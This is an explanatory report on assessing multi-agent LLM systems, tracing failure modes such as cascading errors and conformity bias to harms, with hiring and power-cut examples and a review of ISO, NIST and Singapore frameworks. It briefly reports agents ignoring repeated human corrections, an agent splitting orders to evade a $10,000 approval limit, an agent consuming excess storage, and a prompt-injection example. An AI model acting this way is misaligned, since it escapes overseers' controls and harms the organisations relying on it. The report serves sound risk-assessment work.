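# Mapping multi-agent AI failure modes to organisational, individual and societal harms in risk assessment

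## What failure modes, harms and risks are

Risk assessment of multi-agent AI examines how a group of interacting AI agents can fail, how often it is likely to fail, who would be harmed and how badly. Organisations do this before they deploy such a system, and should repeat it while the system runs. Testers have a growing set of methods for measuring how often agents fail, but who is harmed depends on circumstances outside the system. A mistake that only wastes an afternoon at one company can lead to a stranger losing their job when it happens at another. Mapping failure modes to harms means tracing each way the agents can fail to the people and organisations it could damage.

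The agents in this report run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM agent combines such a model with software that lets it act. The model produces a plan, the software turns the plan into actions such as querying a database or sending an email, and the results go back to the model as input for the next round. A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents that can affect what each other knows or does, whether by exchanging messages or just by sharing a folder or calendar.

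Such systems can arise without anyone designing them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of firms for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* and found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents as of mid-2026. Exceptions included coding tools that start worker agents for sub-tasks, and office assistants that work for different employees and could interact through the same documents.

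### Six failure modes

A failure mode is a specific way in which the system can fail, and its description leaves out who suffers. A convenient starting list comes from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. There Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, picked out six:

- Cascading reliability failures: one agent makes an error, the next accepts it as sound input, and every later step builds on it. In a hypothetical factory, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and the agents after it buy materials, book overtime and reserve trucks to match.
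- Inter-agent communication failures: a message loses or changes its meaning on the way, and the receiving agent may invent the missing detail where a person would have asked.
- Monoculture collapse: agents that run on the same or similar models share blind spots, so they all fail on the same input, and their agreement looks like confirmation.
- Conformity bias: agents fall in with what other agents have already stated, until a claim that started with little behind it has become the group's consensus.
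- Deficient theory of mind: an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what the others know or will do. A pricing agent raises prices to profit from a surge in demand while a stock agent orders for the surge at the old price.
- Mixed motive dynamics: each agent pursues its own target, the targets conflict, and the organisation loses even though every agent scores well.

Phrases like "theory of mind" are shorthand for patterns in the agents' outputs. Reid and colleagues state that they are not suggesting the agents think as people do.

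Monoculture collapse and conformity bias can both appear in the logs as a unanimous wrong answer. Conformity arises while the agents interact, whereas a monoculture is already present once the model has been chosen. Asking each agent the question separately should help to distinguish the two. If all the agents still get it wrong, the shared model is the more likely cause.

Reid and colleagues deliberately kept the scope of their 2025 report narrow. They assume that one organisation configures and deploys every agent, which rules out open marketplaces and hostile outsiders. They look at how agents affect each other and mostly set aside how people work with agents. They also concentrate on agents that fail through incompetence, reasoning that this caused organisations more trouble in 2025 than deception did.

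Six is also an arbitrary number of categories, and other sources use more or fewer. *EAIR* (2026), a paper on interaction risks in enterprise systems, cites a taxonomy called MAST, with fourteen failure modes drawn from annotated runs of seven multi-agent frameworks, and another study with fifteen "emergent" risks. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *New Report*, announced a division into three: miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to cooperate; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate when they should not.

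The Gradient team's 2026 follow-up, by Reid and colleagues, reclassifies conformity bias, model monoculture and mixed-motive dynamics as risk factors, meaning conditions that make a failure more likely but are not failures themselves. For example, an organisation can run five agents on one model for years without trouble. This usage seems better because it keeps an assessor from counting the shared model and the errors it produces as separate failures. The six original names still work as a checklist, provided that the assessor writes down what would go wrong in the system being assessed.

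### From a failure to a harm

Reid and colleagues illustrate communication failure with a hypothetical large urban power cut, in which one agent manages the electrical grid and another drafts public announcements. The grid agent brings a critical substation under control and reports that Substation 7 is now "stable". To engineers, this means the substation is running within acceptable limits and no longer threatens to set off a chain of failures, though it cannot yet carry a full load. The communications agent, trained on crisis-communication templates, takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and issues an alert that power is back downtown and residents may use it normally. Thousands switch on their appliances, the substation overloads, and a second, worse blackout follows.

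Each agent used the word correctly by the standards of its own field, so testing the agents individually would probably have found no problem. Adding some likely harms to the case shows how the terms needed in an assessment differ.

| Term | Meaning | In the power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | A specific way in which the system can fail, whoever suffers from it | The communications agent misreads an engineering term and announces more than the message supports |
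| Susceptibility | How readily a given system shows a failure mode under stated conditions, usually expressed as a rate | The share of such handovers, over repeated trials, that end in a false announcement |
| Consequence | What follows in the world once a failure has occurred | The surge in demand and the second blackout |
| Harm | A consequence that damages an interest of an organisation, a person or a society | A household's night without heating; the utility's repair bill |
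| Severity | How bad a harm is, judged by its size, reach, duration and reversibility | How many homes go cold, for how long, and whether anyone falls ill |
| Risk | A possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity | A night without heating, with an estimate of how probable it is and how bad it would be |

Susceptibility is different from the likelihood of harm. Suppose the agents draft a false announcement in 3 of every 100 trial handovers, and a duty officer who reads the drafts catches two out of three. One handover in 100 then sends the public a false alert, and only some of those alerts will go out while the substation is weak enough to fail. The agents' susceptibility stays at 3%, but the chance of a second blackout is below 1% and varies with the officer's workload and the weather, which the trials don't measure.

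The two Gradient reports describe risk differently. In 2025, Reid and colleagues described a risk as a failure mode together with its probability and the severity of its consequences. In the follow-up, Reid and colleagues make risk depend on the likelihood and severity of the harm. The later wording is safer because an assessor who multiplies the rate of false announcements by the severity of a blackout implicitly assumes that every false announcement causes a blackout.

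The meaning of "consequence" also varies between sources. The International Organization for Standardization's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, defines it as any outcome of an event that affects objectives, whether good or bad. The glossary of the 2026 Gradient report defines it more narrowly, as the harm or governance failure that results when nobody contains a failure mode. ISO's broader definition has the advantage of letting an assessor first list what happens and then debate which parts of it harm anyone.

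Some failures cause little harm. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent hallucinated a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The remaining agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and become corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover it, even though humans repeatedly told them that there had never been a list. The failure involved an invented fact, a cascade and a false consensus, but it wasted only the agents' working time, because no one had lost any real contacts and nobody was waiting for the list.

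*AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in agents, also puts failure modes and real-world harms on separate dimensions. The harms may be physical, financial, psychological or reputational, among others. The distinction is less clear in one of its categories, where an agent's text is itself the danger, as with threats or harassment. The same sentence can then be both the failure and the source of harm, although how much harm it does still depends on who reads it.

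### Where ISO 31000 puts the consequences

ISO's standard is meant for any kind of risk in any organisation. It divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. In practice, people go through these stages more than once.

Risk identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. For a multi-agent system, this includes identifying which of the six failure modes could occur and what consequences each might have.

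Analysis means understanding those risks, including how large they are. ISO asks the analyst to consider the likelihood of events and their consequences, the type and size of those consequences, how well existing controls work, and how much confidence the answers deserve. For the power cut, the analyst would have to estimate the rate of false announcements, the share the duty officer catches, and the number of homes that depend on the substation.

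Evaluation means comparing the result of the analysis with criteria that the organisation should have set at the outset. These criteria express how much risk, and of what kind, it is willing to accept (its risk appetite). The organisation may then decide to do nothing further, consider treating the risk, analyse it more, keep the existing controls or rethink its objectives. The term can cause confusion because AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean measuring a model's performance on a set of tasks, which a risk manager would call analysis.

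ISO includes consequences in risk analysis and also lists them among the things to consider during identification. Reid and colleagues' 2025 summary of the stages likewise includes both "impact and likelihood" in analysis, but their own techniques cover only likelihood. They leave out impact and severity because these depend on the particular deployment, how the system is used and the organisation's risk appetite. They leave the deploying organisation to work out what each failure would do.

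Two of those reasons are good ones, since someone writing for all organisations cannot know how many homes depend on a particular substation. Risk appetite is an odder reason. It belongs to evaluation, because it affects whether a blackout is acceptable but not how many people lose power. An organisation could find out what a failure would do, and to whom, without deciding its risk appetite.

A team could run every test in the Gradient report, get a respectable set of failure rates, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable without having analysed the impact of those failures. Reid and colleagues call the mapping of failure modes to organisational impacts "the critical step" between analysis and evaluation. Near the end of the report, they spend about a page on impact, with questions about how far a harm spreads, how fast, whether anyone can reverse it and what other harms it triggers.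 The report describes simulations, log analysis and adversarial tests for assessing likelihood, but it offers no comparable procedure for answering the questions about impact, which is what mapping failure modes to harms has to supply.

A published severity score may not suit a particular risk assessment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent failures and remedies, scores severity by the scope of the possible harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy when it fails and the chance of detecting the failure before it does damage. The survey describes these ratings as illustrative and unvalidated, and where the consequences depend heavily on context, it rates a typical high-stakes case. The scores also include detectability, which affects whether harm happens more than how bad it is. An assessor who copied such a score and then separately allowed for the duty officer would therefore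 count the officer's effect twice.

### Three levels of harm, and whose decision it is

Reid and colleagues sort harms by who bears them, as existing AI risk standards do. Agents can harm an organisation by committing it to millions in materials it does not need, as in the hypothetical factory. Conformity bias in a hiring system can harm an individual by producing an unfair outcome for an applicant. Financial analysis agents with a shared blind spot can harm society by making the same wrong trades together and destabilising part of a market. Those trades also lose money for the firm that runs the agents, so a single failure can need an entry at more than one level.

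Risk assessments that don't consider organisational, individual and societal harms separately tend to overlook harm to outsiders. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and its guidelines concern risks that organisations face. A rejected applicant's lost income doesn't appear to affect the employer's objectives unless the applicant sues. ISO does tell decision makers to take account of the organisation's obligations and of consequences for people outside it, so the standard leaves room for the applicant's loss. But assessors have to remember to include it, which is easier if they consider each level separately.

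ISO holds top management accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies such as boards accountable for overseeing it. It also asks for named risk owners with the authority to act. The Gradient report is written for much the same people, including system owners, risk staff and executives up to board level. None of them can do the assessment alone. The engineers who can measure a failure rate may not know who lives downtown, and the people who do may never have seen the agents' messages. This is a reason to take seriously ISO's advice to involve affected parties and people with different expertise in every step. ISO offers the standard as guidance and rules out its use for certification.

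The assessment informs a decision about deployment. In the 2026 follow-up, Reid and colleagues leave it to the deploying organisation to decide which controls a use warrants, and whether those controls are enough for the system to go live. Where little harm is possible, the organisation may accept a higher failure rate with fewer controls. The managers of the hypothetical utility might let the communications agent publish notices of routine maintenance unsupervised but require an engineer to read the draft before it announces that power is back, even though the agent and its error rate are the same in both cases.

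## Describing the deployment, and why harm depends on it

A failure rate describes how the agents behaved under test conditions. To estimate harm from it, assessors also need a written record of the deployment: what the agents decide, what they have permission to do, how many cases they handle, whose cases those are, who checks the results, how fast mistakes take effect, whether anyone can undo them, what the agents replace, and what the organisation's risk appetite is. Any of these can change while the failure rate stays the same. Singapore's framework for AI agents also lists factors that affect impact.

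### The same failure rate in two deployments

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses a panel of four LLM agents to screen 20,000 job applications a year. The agents comment on each application, see each other's comments, and decide together whether the applicant gets an interview. In 3% of applications, one agent makes a mistake (such as overlooking a qualification), the other three adopt it, and the panel rejects someone it should have put through. This failure mode is conformity bias. If each person applies once, it causes 600 people a year (20,000 × 0.03) to lose the chance of an interview.

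Reid and colleagues describe a contrasting case, a hypothetical consulting firm where a panel of agents plans a product launch. One agent favours aggressive social-media campaigns, the others go along, and the final plan leaves out the trade shows and business partnerships that would have suited the product better. Suppose the panel writes 50 plans a year and fails in this way 3% of the time (these numbers are also invented). It would then produce an average of 1.5 weak plans a year, and about one year in five would have none if the failures are independent. A manager reads each plan before the firm spends any money on it.

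| What to record | Hiring panel (invented) | Marketing panel (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who gets an interview | How to launch a product |
| Permissions | Mark an application as rejected and email the applicant | Save a draft |
| Exposure | 20,000 applications a year | 50 plans a year |
| People affected | Applicants | The firm and its clients |
| Later checks | None on rejections, in the simplest version | A manager reads every plan |
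| Speed | The email goes out the same day | Weeks pass before launch |
| Reversibility | Possible until someone else has the job | Possible until the money is spent |
| Baseline | Recruiters reading applications | Consultants writing plans |
| Risk appetite | For senior managers to set in advance | For senior managers to set in advance |

A test of conformity bias would give both panels the same result, even though one wrongly turns away 600 people and the other produces one or two poor drafts that a manager can still reject.

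### What the agents decide, and for whom

The assessor should start by describing how the system's output affects the decision. If the hiring panel only sorted applications into the order in which recruiters read them, the same 3% would move 600 applications down the pile, but a recruiter who read the whole pile would still reach them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents whose output a person approves before it takes effect from agents whose output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, they argue, may make a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The record has to describe what people actually do with the output, because a low place in the order amounts to a rejection if recruiters stop reading after the first hundred applications.

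An agent's permissions determine what its mistakes can affect. Reid and colleagues cite The AI Scientist, an agent given access to code and files so that it could carry out research with little supervision. In one run, it changed an experiment to save a copy of its progress at every step, and the copies took up nearly a terabyte of storage. With a storage limit, the same change would probably have caused only a failed run. The hiring panel would likewise do less damage if it could recommend a rejection but not send the email. Assessors should list permissions for the whole group as well as for each agent, because some agents can create others. In their 2026 follow-up, Reid and colleagues advise generally giving a new agent only a subset of its parent's permissions.

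Exposure is the number of cases, people or decisions that a failure could affect. If the employer doubles its recruitment to 40,000 applications, the panel will wrongly reject 1,200 people a year, even if the agents stay the same. This effect is simple to calculate, but it is easily missed because a second department can start using the panel without anyone repeating the assessment.

The harm also depends on who bears the errors. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a simulation in which an LLM chose four candidates for interview from pools of ten résumés. Five had summaries written by people, and the other five were versions of the same résumés with summaries written by the same LLM. On average across three models, candidates with the LLM's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. Every pool produced six rejections whether or not the LLM was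 biased, so the number of rejections could not have revealed the problem.

Something similar could be true of the 600 people in the invented example. Suppose that a fifth of the applicants wrote their applications without an LLM, and that the panel wrongly rejects 11% of them but only 1% of everyone else. It would then wrongly reject 440 people from the smaller group and 160 from the larger one, and the overall rate would still be 3%. An assessor who records only "applicants" would have no reason to look for this difference. The harm also depends on what the applicants stand to lose, since a rejection harms someone with three other offers less than someone who has been out of work for a year.

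### Whether anyone can stop the failure or undo it

Interception means that a later check stops a failure before it reaches a final decision or an outsider. If a recruiter reread every rejection and caught half of the wrongful ones, 300 people would lose their interviews instead of 600. But a human reviewer may not catch much. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from simulated LLMs that favoured some racial groups. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the advice up to 90% of the time. According to *BiasLab* (2026), people without AI assistance selected candidates from the different groups at equal rates.

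The 90% figure is a maximum from an experiment on racial preferences, so it does not show how often a recruiter would catch the invented panel's errors. The experiment is still a reason to test the recruiter and the agents together. A recruiter who reads the application before seeing the panel's verdict might also catch more errors than one who reads the verdict first.

Checks can change after an assessor has recorded them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had probably not stopped paying attention. But watching and interrupting is a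 different check from approving each action, and it would work badly for the hiring panel if the rejection emails are sent before anyone looks.

Speed determines how many failures happen before someone notices. If the 20,000 applications arrive evenly over the year and the employer discovers the problem after a month, the panel will have wrongly rejected about 50 people. If they all arrive for one graduate recruitment deadline and the panel processes them overnight, it will have wrongly rejected all 600 by morning. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can spread through a system of agents faster than people can intervene, and that agents can overwhelm oversight designed for the pace of human work. They add that an organisation can run many copies of one agent, each with the same flaw, whereas a team of recruiters would probably make different mistakes.

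Reversibility is hard to record. Anthropic examined 998,481 individual actions by agents running on its models and estimated that 0.8% of them, about 8,000, were irreversible. Its example is an email to a customer, which is much like a rejection email. Claude classified the actions without seeing everything that happened in the customers' systems. A technically reversible action can also have permanent effects. The employer can change "rejected" back to "shortlisted", but if it has already hired someone else, the applicant is no better off. For each decision, the assessor should note the last moment at which a correction would still help the person affected, and whether they would know to ask for one.

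### What the agents replaced

The harm from a new system should be judged partly against whatever did the job before. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing a multi-agent system with a single agent, a human team, the best possible result (if known), and its own past performance.

Suppose the 3% covers all the panel's wrongful rejections at the invented employer. If its recruiters used to reject 5% of applicants wrongly, or 1,000 people a year, the panel wrongly rejects 400 fewer. If the recruiters' rate was 1%, the panel wrongly rejects 400 more. A real assessor would have to check that the 3% covers every wrongful rejection, because a panel that conforms to one agent's error in 3% of cases may reject other people wrongly for other reasons, and comparing one kind of agent error with all human errors would make the agents look more accurate than they are.

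The human baseline is uncertain too, because the participants who selected evenly without AI were taking part in an experiment. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* also cites a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. An employer will have to check its own past decisions to find out how fair its recruiters were. Even if the panel rejects fewer people overall, it may reject some whom the recruiters would have accepted, and those people would be worse off.

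### Whether harm can be a property of the agents alone

Reid and colleagues left impact out of their 2025 report because it depends on context. In their August 2026 report, they concluded that the same failure mode can therefore justify very different controls in two deployments. Both reports apply an older argument to groups of agents.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a version of that argument in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), where they propose evaluating AI at three layers. For misinformation, an evaluator can test whether a system produces false statements (capability), whether its users end up believing them (human interaction), and whether public knowledge suffers (systemic impact). The second result depends on who the users are and whether the product labels its output, and the third depends on things like fact-checking institutions.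 A good or bad result at the first layer therefore doesn't settle the other two. In the hiring example, the 3% belongs to the capability layer, while whether a recruiter overrules the panel is a question about human interaction.

Weidinger and colleagues take this approach from system safety, a branch of engineering that developed because checking parts one at a time works poorly when people and software can interact in many ways. The approach seems to suit multi-agent systems, given failures like the misread "stable" in the power cut.

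Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, it only makes sense to ask whether an AI system is safe in a specified context. They use phishing as an example of misuse. A phishing email can read just like an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the malicious part is the attachment or the linked page, which the model never sees. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

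This reasoning applies only in part to the hiring panel. Its agents might have all the information they need and still reject the wrong person, so missing context isn't the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly outside misuse, to problems such as bias and accidents. For accidental failures, Weidinger and colleagues provide better support. The difference between 20,000 cases and 50 is enough to show that a failure rate alone can't determine the amount of harm.

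The opposing view is that people can put limits on some harms in advance. Other industries do this: the US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues bring the idea to AI agents. They write down constraints an agent must not violate, use an LLM to look for violations, and give each violation a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is then:

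safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The tests simulated customer service, with constraints such as verifying a customer's identity and charging the right amount. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across the models tested. A developer can find this out before any real customer loses money, and an assessor should take it into account.

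However, the formula gives the two invented panels oddly similar scores. If a wrongful rejection has a severity of 1, the hiring panel scores 1 − 0.03 × 1 = 0.97. If a weak marketing plan has a severity of 0.25, the marketing panel scores 0.9925. The scores are close because the formula works per task and leaves out exposure. Choosing the severities also required knowing what each panel was for. Rabanser and colleagues don't present the score as a full account of harm. They acknowledge that their metrics involve subjective choices, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good averages don't hide rare disasters.

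Permissions are a more promising basis for a limit. An agent that can only save drafts cannot itself pay a supplier, whichever model it runs on. But limits on single actions can fail when agents interact. In a hypothetical retail case from Reid and colleagues, one agent requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and another responds by splitting its large orders into purchases of $9,999, which leaves total spending without a limit. Permissions also reveal little about how much people rely on an output. For example, the hiring panel's power to change one database field looks trivial on a list of permissions.

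The sector an agent works in gives a rough first guess at how much harm it could do. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of agents' actions from 1 to 10, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, compared with 1.7 for sending meeting reminders. Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation, so these ratings are better for deciding where to look first than for estimating harm. Risk also varies a lot within a sector. In recruitment, for example, one agent might schedule interviews while another decides who gets them.

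Sometimes a system's capabilities are enough to assess harm. If a system cannot produce an output, there is no need to assess the harm that output would do. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that some outputs, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, are harmful however they are used. Cullen (2024) replies to them in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment. This claim is about where to put safeguards, and is compatible with harm depending on context. For example, an employer could change the model to reduce conformity but would still need to know how many people apply.

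Before deployment, an assessor can rule out some harms and set an upper limit on how severe others could be, especially where permissions are narrow. Estimating how much harm will occur within those limits still requires the deployment record.

### Facts about the deployment and judgements by the assessor

"It depends on context" can refer to facts that vary between deployments or to value judgements. Assessors who disagree about the number of applications, the share of rejections that a recruiter rereads or the time before someone fills the job can look up or measure the answer. Whether 600 wrongful rejections are tolerable is a value judgement, and assessors with identical records could reasonably disagree about it.

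Risk appetite is also a value judgement, but it can affect harm indirectly. If the employer raises it and then removes the recruiter's check or uses the panel for more jobs, the harm grows even if the failure rate stays the same. Reid and colleagues find that startups tend to have a higher risk appetite when they deploy autonomous agents. A startup might therefore launch a panel that a bank would hold back, even if both expected it to wrongly reject the same number of people. ISO recommends setting these criteria at the outset, which should keep an organisation from choosing a limit to fit what the system already achieves.

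Some entries in the record mix facts with value judgements. How often recruiters used to make mistakes is a fact, but deciding that the panel only has to do no worse is a value judgement. Calling a rejection "wrongful" relies on a view of what the job requires. Weidinger and colleagues argue that value judgements enter an evaluation from the start, when someone chooses which harms to measure and how. They compare a news application with a creative writing tool. Both could take the same test for factual errors, with different thresholds for passing. The thresholds differ partly because people may rely on the news application for the truth, which is a factual matter, but how many errors those people should have to put up with is a value judgement.

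Weidinger and colleagues want such thresholds to come from legitimate processes, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected. This would be difficult for the invented employer, whose applicants have no say in how much risk it accepts. Weidinger and colleagues recommend identifying and documenting the value choices as a first step. In the deployment record, the assessor could mark each entry as a measurement, an estimate or a judgement, and name the person who made each judgement. An applicant who later challenges the employer's decision to accept 600 wrongful rejections could then find out who made it.

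## Choosing a published framework

A deployment record describes what the agents do and who depends on them, but an assessor still has to decide which harms to look for and how to combine them with failure rates. Published frameworks can help with both. Using one saves an organisation from inventing its own categories and makes assessments of different systems easier to compare.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a framework for AI of any kind, and ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have jointly published two standards with the same scope. Two frameworks from Singapore deal specifically with agents. Each of these covers some of the steps between a failure and a harm, but none converts a measured failure rate, such as the 3% in the invented hiring panel example, into an estimate of who would be harmed and what they would lose.

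### Whose harm the frameworks count

Reid and colleagues state in a footnote to their 2025 report that NIST and ISO/IEC use the same organisational, individual and societal levels of harm as they do. Their claim is close to ISO/IEC's wording but simplifies NIST's.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet as things that AI can harm. A diagram in the same chapter, *Framing Risk*, sorts examples under people, organisations and ecosystems, and divides people into individuals, groups and society. These categories can change how a harm is classified. Reid and colleagues give trading agents that destabilise a market as an example of societal harm, but NIST would probably put this under ecosystems, which include the global financial system and supply chains as well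 as the natural environment.

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (ISO/IEC 23894, 2023) comes closer to the three levels, as it mentions "AI-related risks to the organization, individuals and societies". The phrase appears in a table, in a passage about learning from an organisation's other management systems, such as quality and safety. The same table includes guidance to consider how AI affects the environment and human rights, so an assessor shouldn't treat the three groups as a complete list.

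A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers impacts on individuals, groups and societies but leaves the organisation's own losses to other kinds of assessment.

Three levels are still enough for most assessments if the assessor decides in advance where the awkward cases go:

- Groups fit best at the individual level, with a separate count for each group. In the invented hiring example where 440 of the 600 wrongful rejections fall on people who wrote their applications without an LLM, each of the 440 has lost an interview, and the count shows that the losses are uneven. If the pattern spreads across many employers, it also needs an entry under society.
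- Other organisations belong at the organisational level, on their own lines. A weak launch plan from the invented marketing panel could cost the client more than it costs the consulting firm, and a single line for "the organisation" would hide this.
- The environment can go under society, again on its own line, since an assessor who is thinking about markets and public trust could easily forget it.

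Reid and colleagues also credit NIST and ISO/IEC with systematic methodologies for assessing impacts. This seems generous to NIST, which describes a lack of consensus on how to measure AI risk and says the degree of harm can be hard to assess.

### What NIST and ISO/IEC leave to the assessor

NIST's framework has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In Map, an organisation establishes the context and identifies the related risks. According to a comparison by BSA, a software trade association, the first item in Map is to understand and document the system's purposes, the relevant laws and norms, the settings in which people will use it, and its possible good and bad effects, including those on individuals, communities and organisations. An assessor with a good deployment record has already done much of this.

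In Map, the assessor therefore works from the context to the possible impacts. For the hiring panel, this should lead the assessor to record that applicants could lose interviews, especially since NIST warns that the people an AI system harms are not always its users. But the assessor would have to identify conformity bias and other failure modes without the framework's help, because NIST wrote it for AI systems in general and did not build it around the ways agents fail.

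NIST also leaves risk tolerance to the organisation, the law and sector norms. But if severe harm is already happening or significant harm is imminent, it says development and deployment should stop safely until someone can manage the risk.

NIST is revising the framework, so its categories may change. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. An organisation that uses version 1.0 should record the version number and keep its own list of harms, because harms to applicants or the environment can still occur if NIST removes them from its examples.

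ISO/IEC 23894 follows the structure of ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds advice about AI, though for some of the general principles it offers no "specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018." The useful additions include annexes on common objectives and sources of risk, and a reminder that AI can bring in new stakeholders whom the organisation should consult. The standard also advises considering the whole system, with all its technologies, and its effects on stakeholders. This advice suits multi-agent systems but doesn't specify which interactions to examine.

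The main weakness of ISO/IEC 23894 is that it starts from the needs and objectives of the organisation, as ISO 31000 does. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a criticism that ISO/IEC's focus on organisations fits poorly with the EU's AI Act, which centres on people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The paper's own vocabulary separates a consequence, which affects objectives, from an impact, which is the consequence's effect on individuals, groups, society or the environment. In the hiring example, the consequence would be a shortlist that omits a good candidate, and the impact would be that candidate's lost interview. This distinction would make it harder for an employer to consider only its own loss.

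ISO/IEC 42005 helps with that second step. ISO (2025) presents it as complementing the risk management standard by concentrating on effects on people and society. The assessor examines the system's purpose, data, models and deployment environment, then the people it directly affects and other interested parties, and then benefits and harms. The document also has a section on system failures and foreseeable misuse. Of the three general documents, it comes closest to linking a failure to its effects on people.

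The organisation still has to make the hardest choices. Under ISO/IEC's final draft of January 2025, an organisation that assesses only "high-risk" systems has to define "high-risk" itself, and it can use a shorter assessment to decide which systems need the full one. If several AI systems are connected, the organisation should consider whether to assess them together. It clearly should for the hiring panel, because the four agents comment on each other's work and separate assessments could all miss the conformity.

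*Impact Matters!* (2026), which presents an audit method for AI projects, criticises ISO/IEC 42005 for naming topics without providing concrete questions. The published standard does include an example template and a taxonomy of harms and benefits. But assessors still have to turn a heading like "impact of AI system failure" into specific questions, such as how many applicants the panel rejects and whether any of them can appeal.

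An organisation that changes framework doesn't have to repeat all this work. NIST has published tables that match the functions of its framework to clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 and of a draft of ISO/IEC 42005.

### Singapore's factors for impact and likelihood

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives more specific help with agents. Version 1.5, published in May 2026, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA lists factors that affect impact and factors that affect likelihood, and says that neither list is exhaustive.

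The factors that affect impact are:

- the domain and use case, including how much error it can tolerate and how many important business processes depend on the agent
- access to sensitive data, particularly if the agent can store it between sessions
- access to external systems, to which the agent could leak data or send too many requests
- the scope of the agent's actions, such as whether it can change data or only read it
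- whether anyone can easily reverse those actions

The factors that affect likelihood are:

- autonomy, since an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one following a set procedure
- the complexity of the task
- access to external systems, because untrusted content can contain malicious instructions
- use of an agent that an outside party provides or operates, which may limit what the organisation can see and control
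- the complexity of the system, including multiple agents that make decisions together or hand work to each other

These lists separate the two invented panels, since the hiring panel handles personal data and emails outsiders, while the marketing panel only saves drafts.

The impact factors don't include exposure, the number of people affected, so the assessor should add it. External access appears under both headings, for different reasons. Recording what an agent can send out and what it can take in as separate items keeps one broad answer from raising both ratings.

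IMDA pays more attention to interactions than NIST or ISO/IEC do. It draws on Gradient's work and describes miscoordination, conflict and collusion between agents. In its example of conflict, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue agent blocks large ones. It also warns of agent sprawl, where an organisation creates agents faster than it can track them. IMDA places system complexity under likelihood but notes that unexpected interactions can also compound the damage, so an assessor should consider them under impact too.

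IMDA lists erroneous, unauthorised and unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems as types of risk, and notes that the exact harm depends on the action. A wrongly booked appointment, for example, might waste an hour or delay a patient's treatment, and IMDA leaves the assessor to work out which harm could follow.

There is no scoring formula either, though IMDA includes a case study of how one company made its own. Dayos, which sells enterprise automation, scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, went to an agent with no engineer involved. Another 30% needed an engineer's approval, and the agent wasn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which included security changes.

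This is a sensible pattern for a small internal system, but the categories need to be defined carefully. For example, Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it back, but it can't undo what the impostor has already read.

### Tracing and scoring an entry

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the framework with the most explicit chain, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. It links each risk to an element of the system, a failure mode and a hazard. The elements are an agent's components (such as its model and memory), the system's design (such as how the agents are connected), and its capabilities (such as running code or making payments). ARC's three failure modes are that the agent fails, someone manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions.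 These are much broader than Gradient's six. The hazards fall into nine categories under security and safety.

One of their worked examples is a hypothetical agentic system called Researcher, which searches the web and writes reports. They trace and score one of its risks as follows:

1. The element is the capability to search the internet.
2. The failure mode is external manipulation, in which a malicious website contains instructions that the agent follows.
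3. The hazards include every security and safety category, since a manipulated agent could do many different things.
4. The impact is 4 out of 5, because the effects could extend beyond the system and damage the company's reputation.
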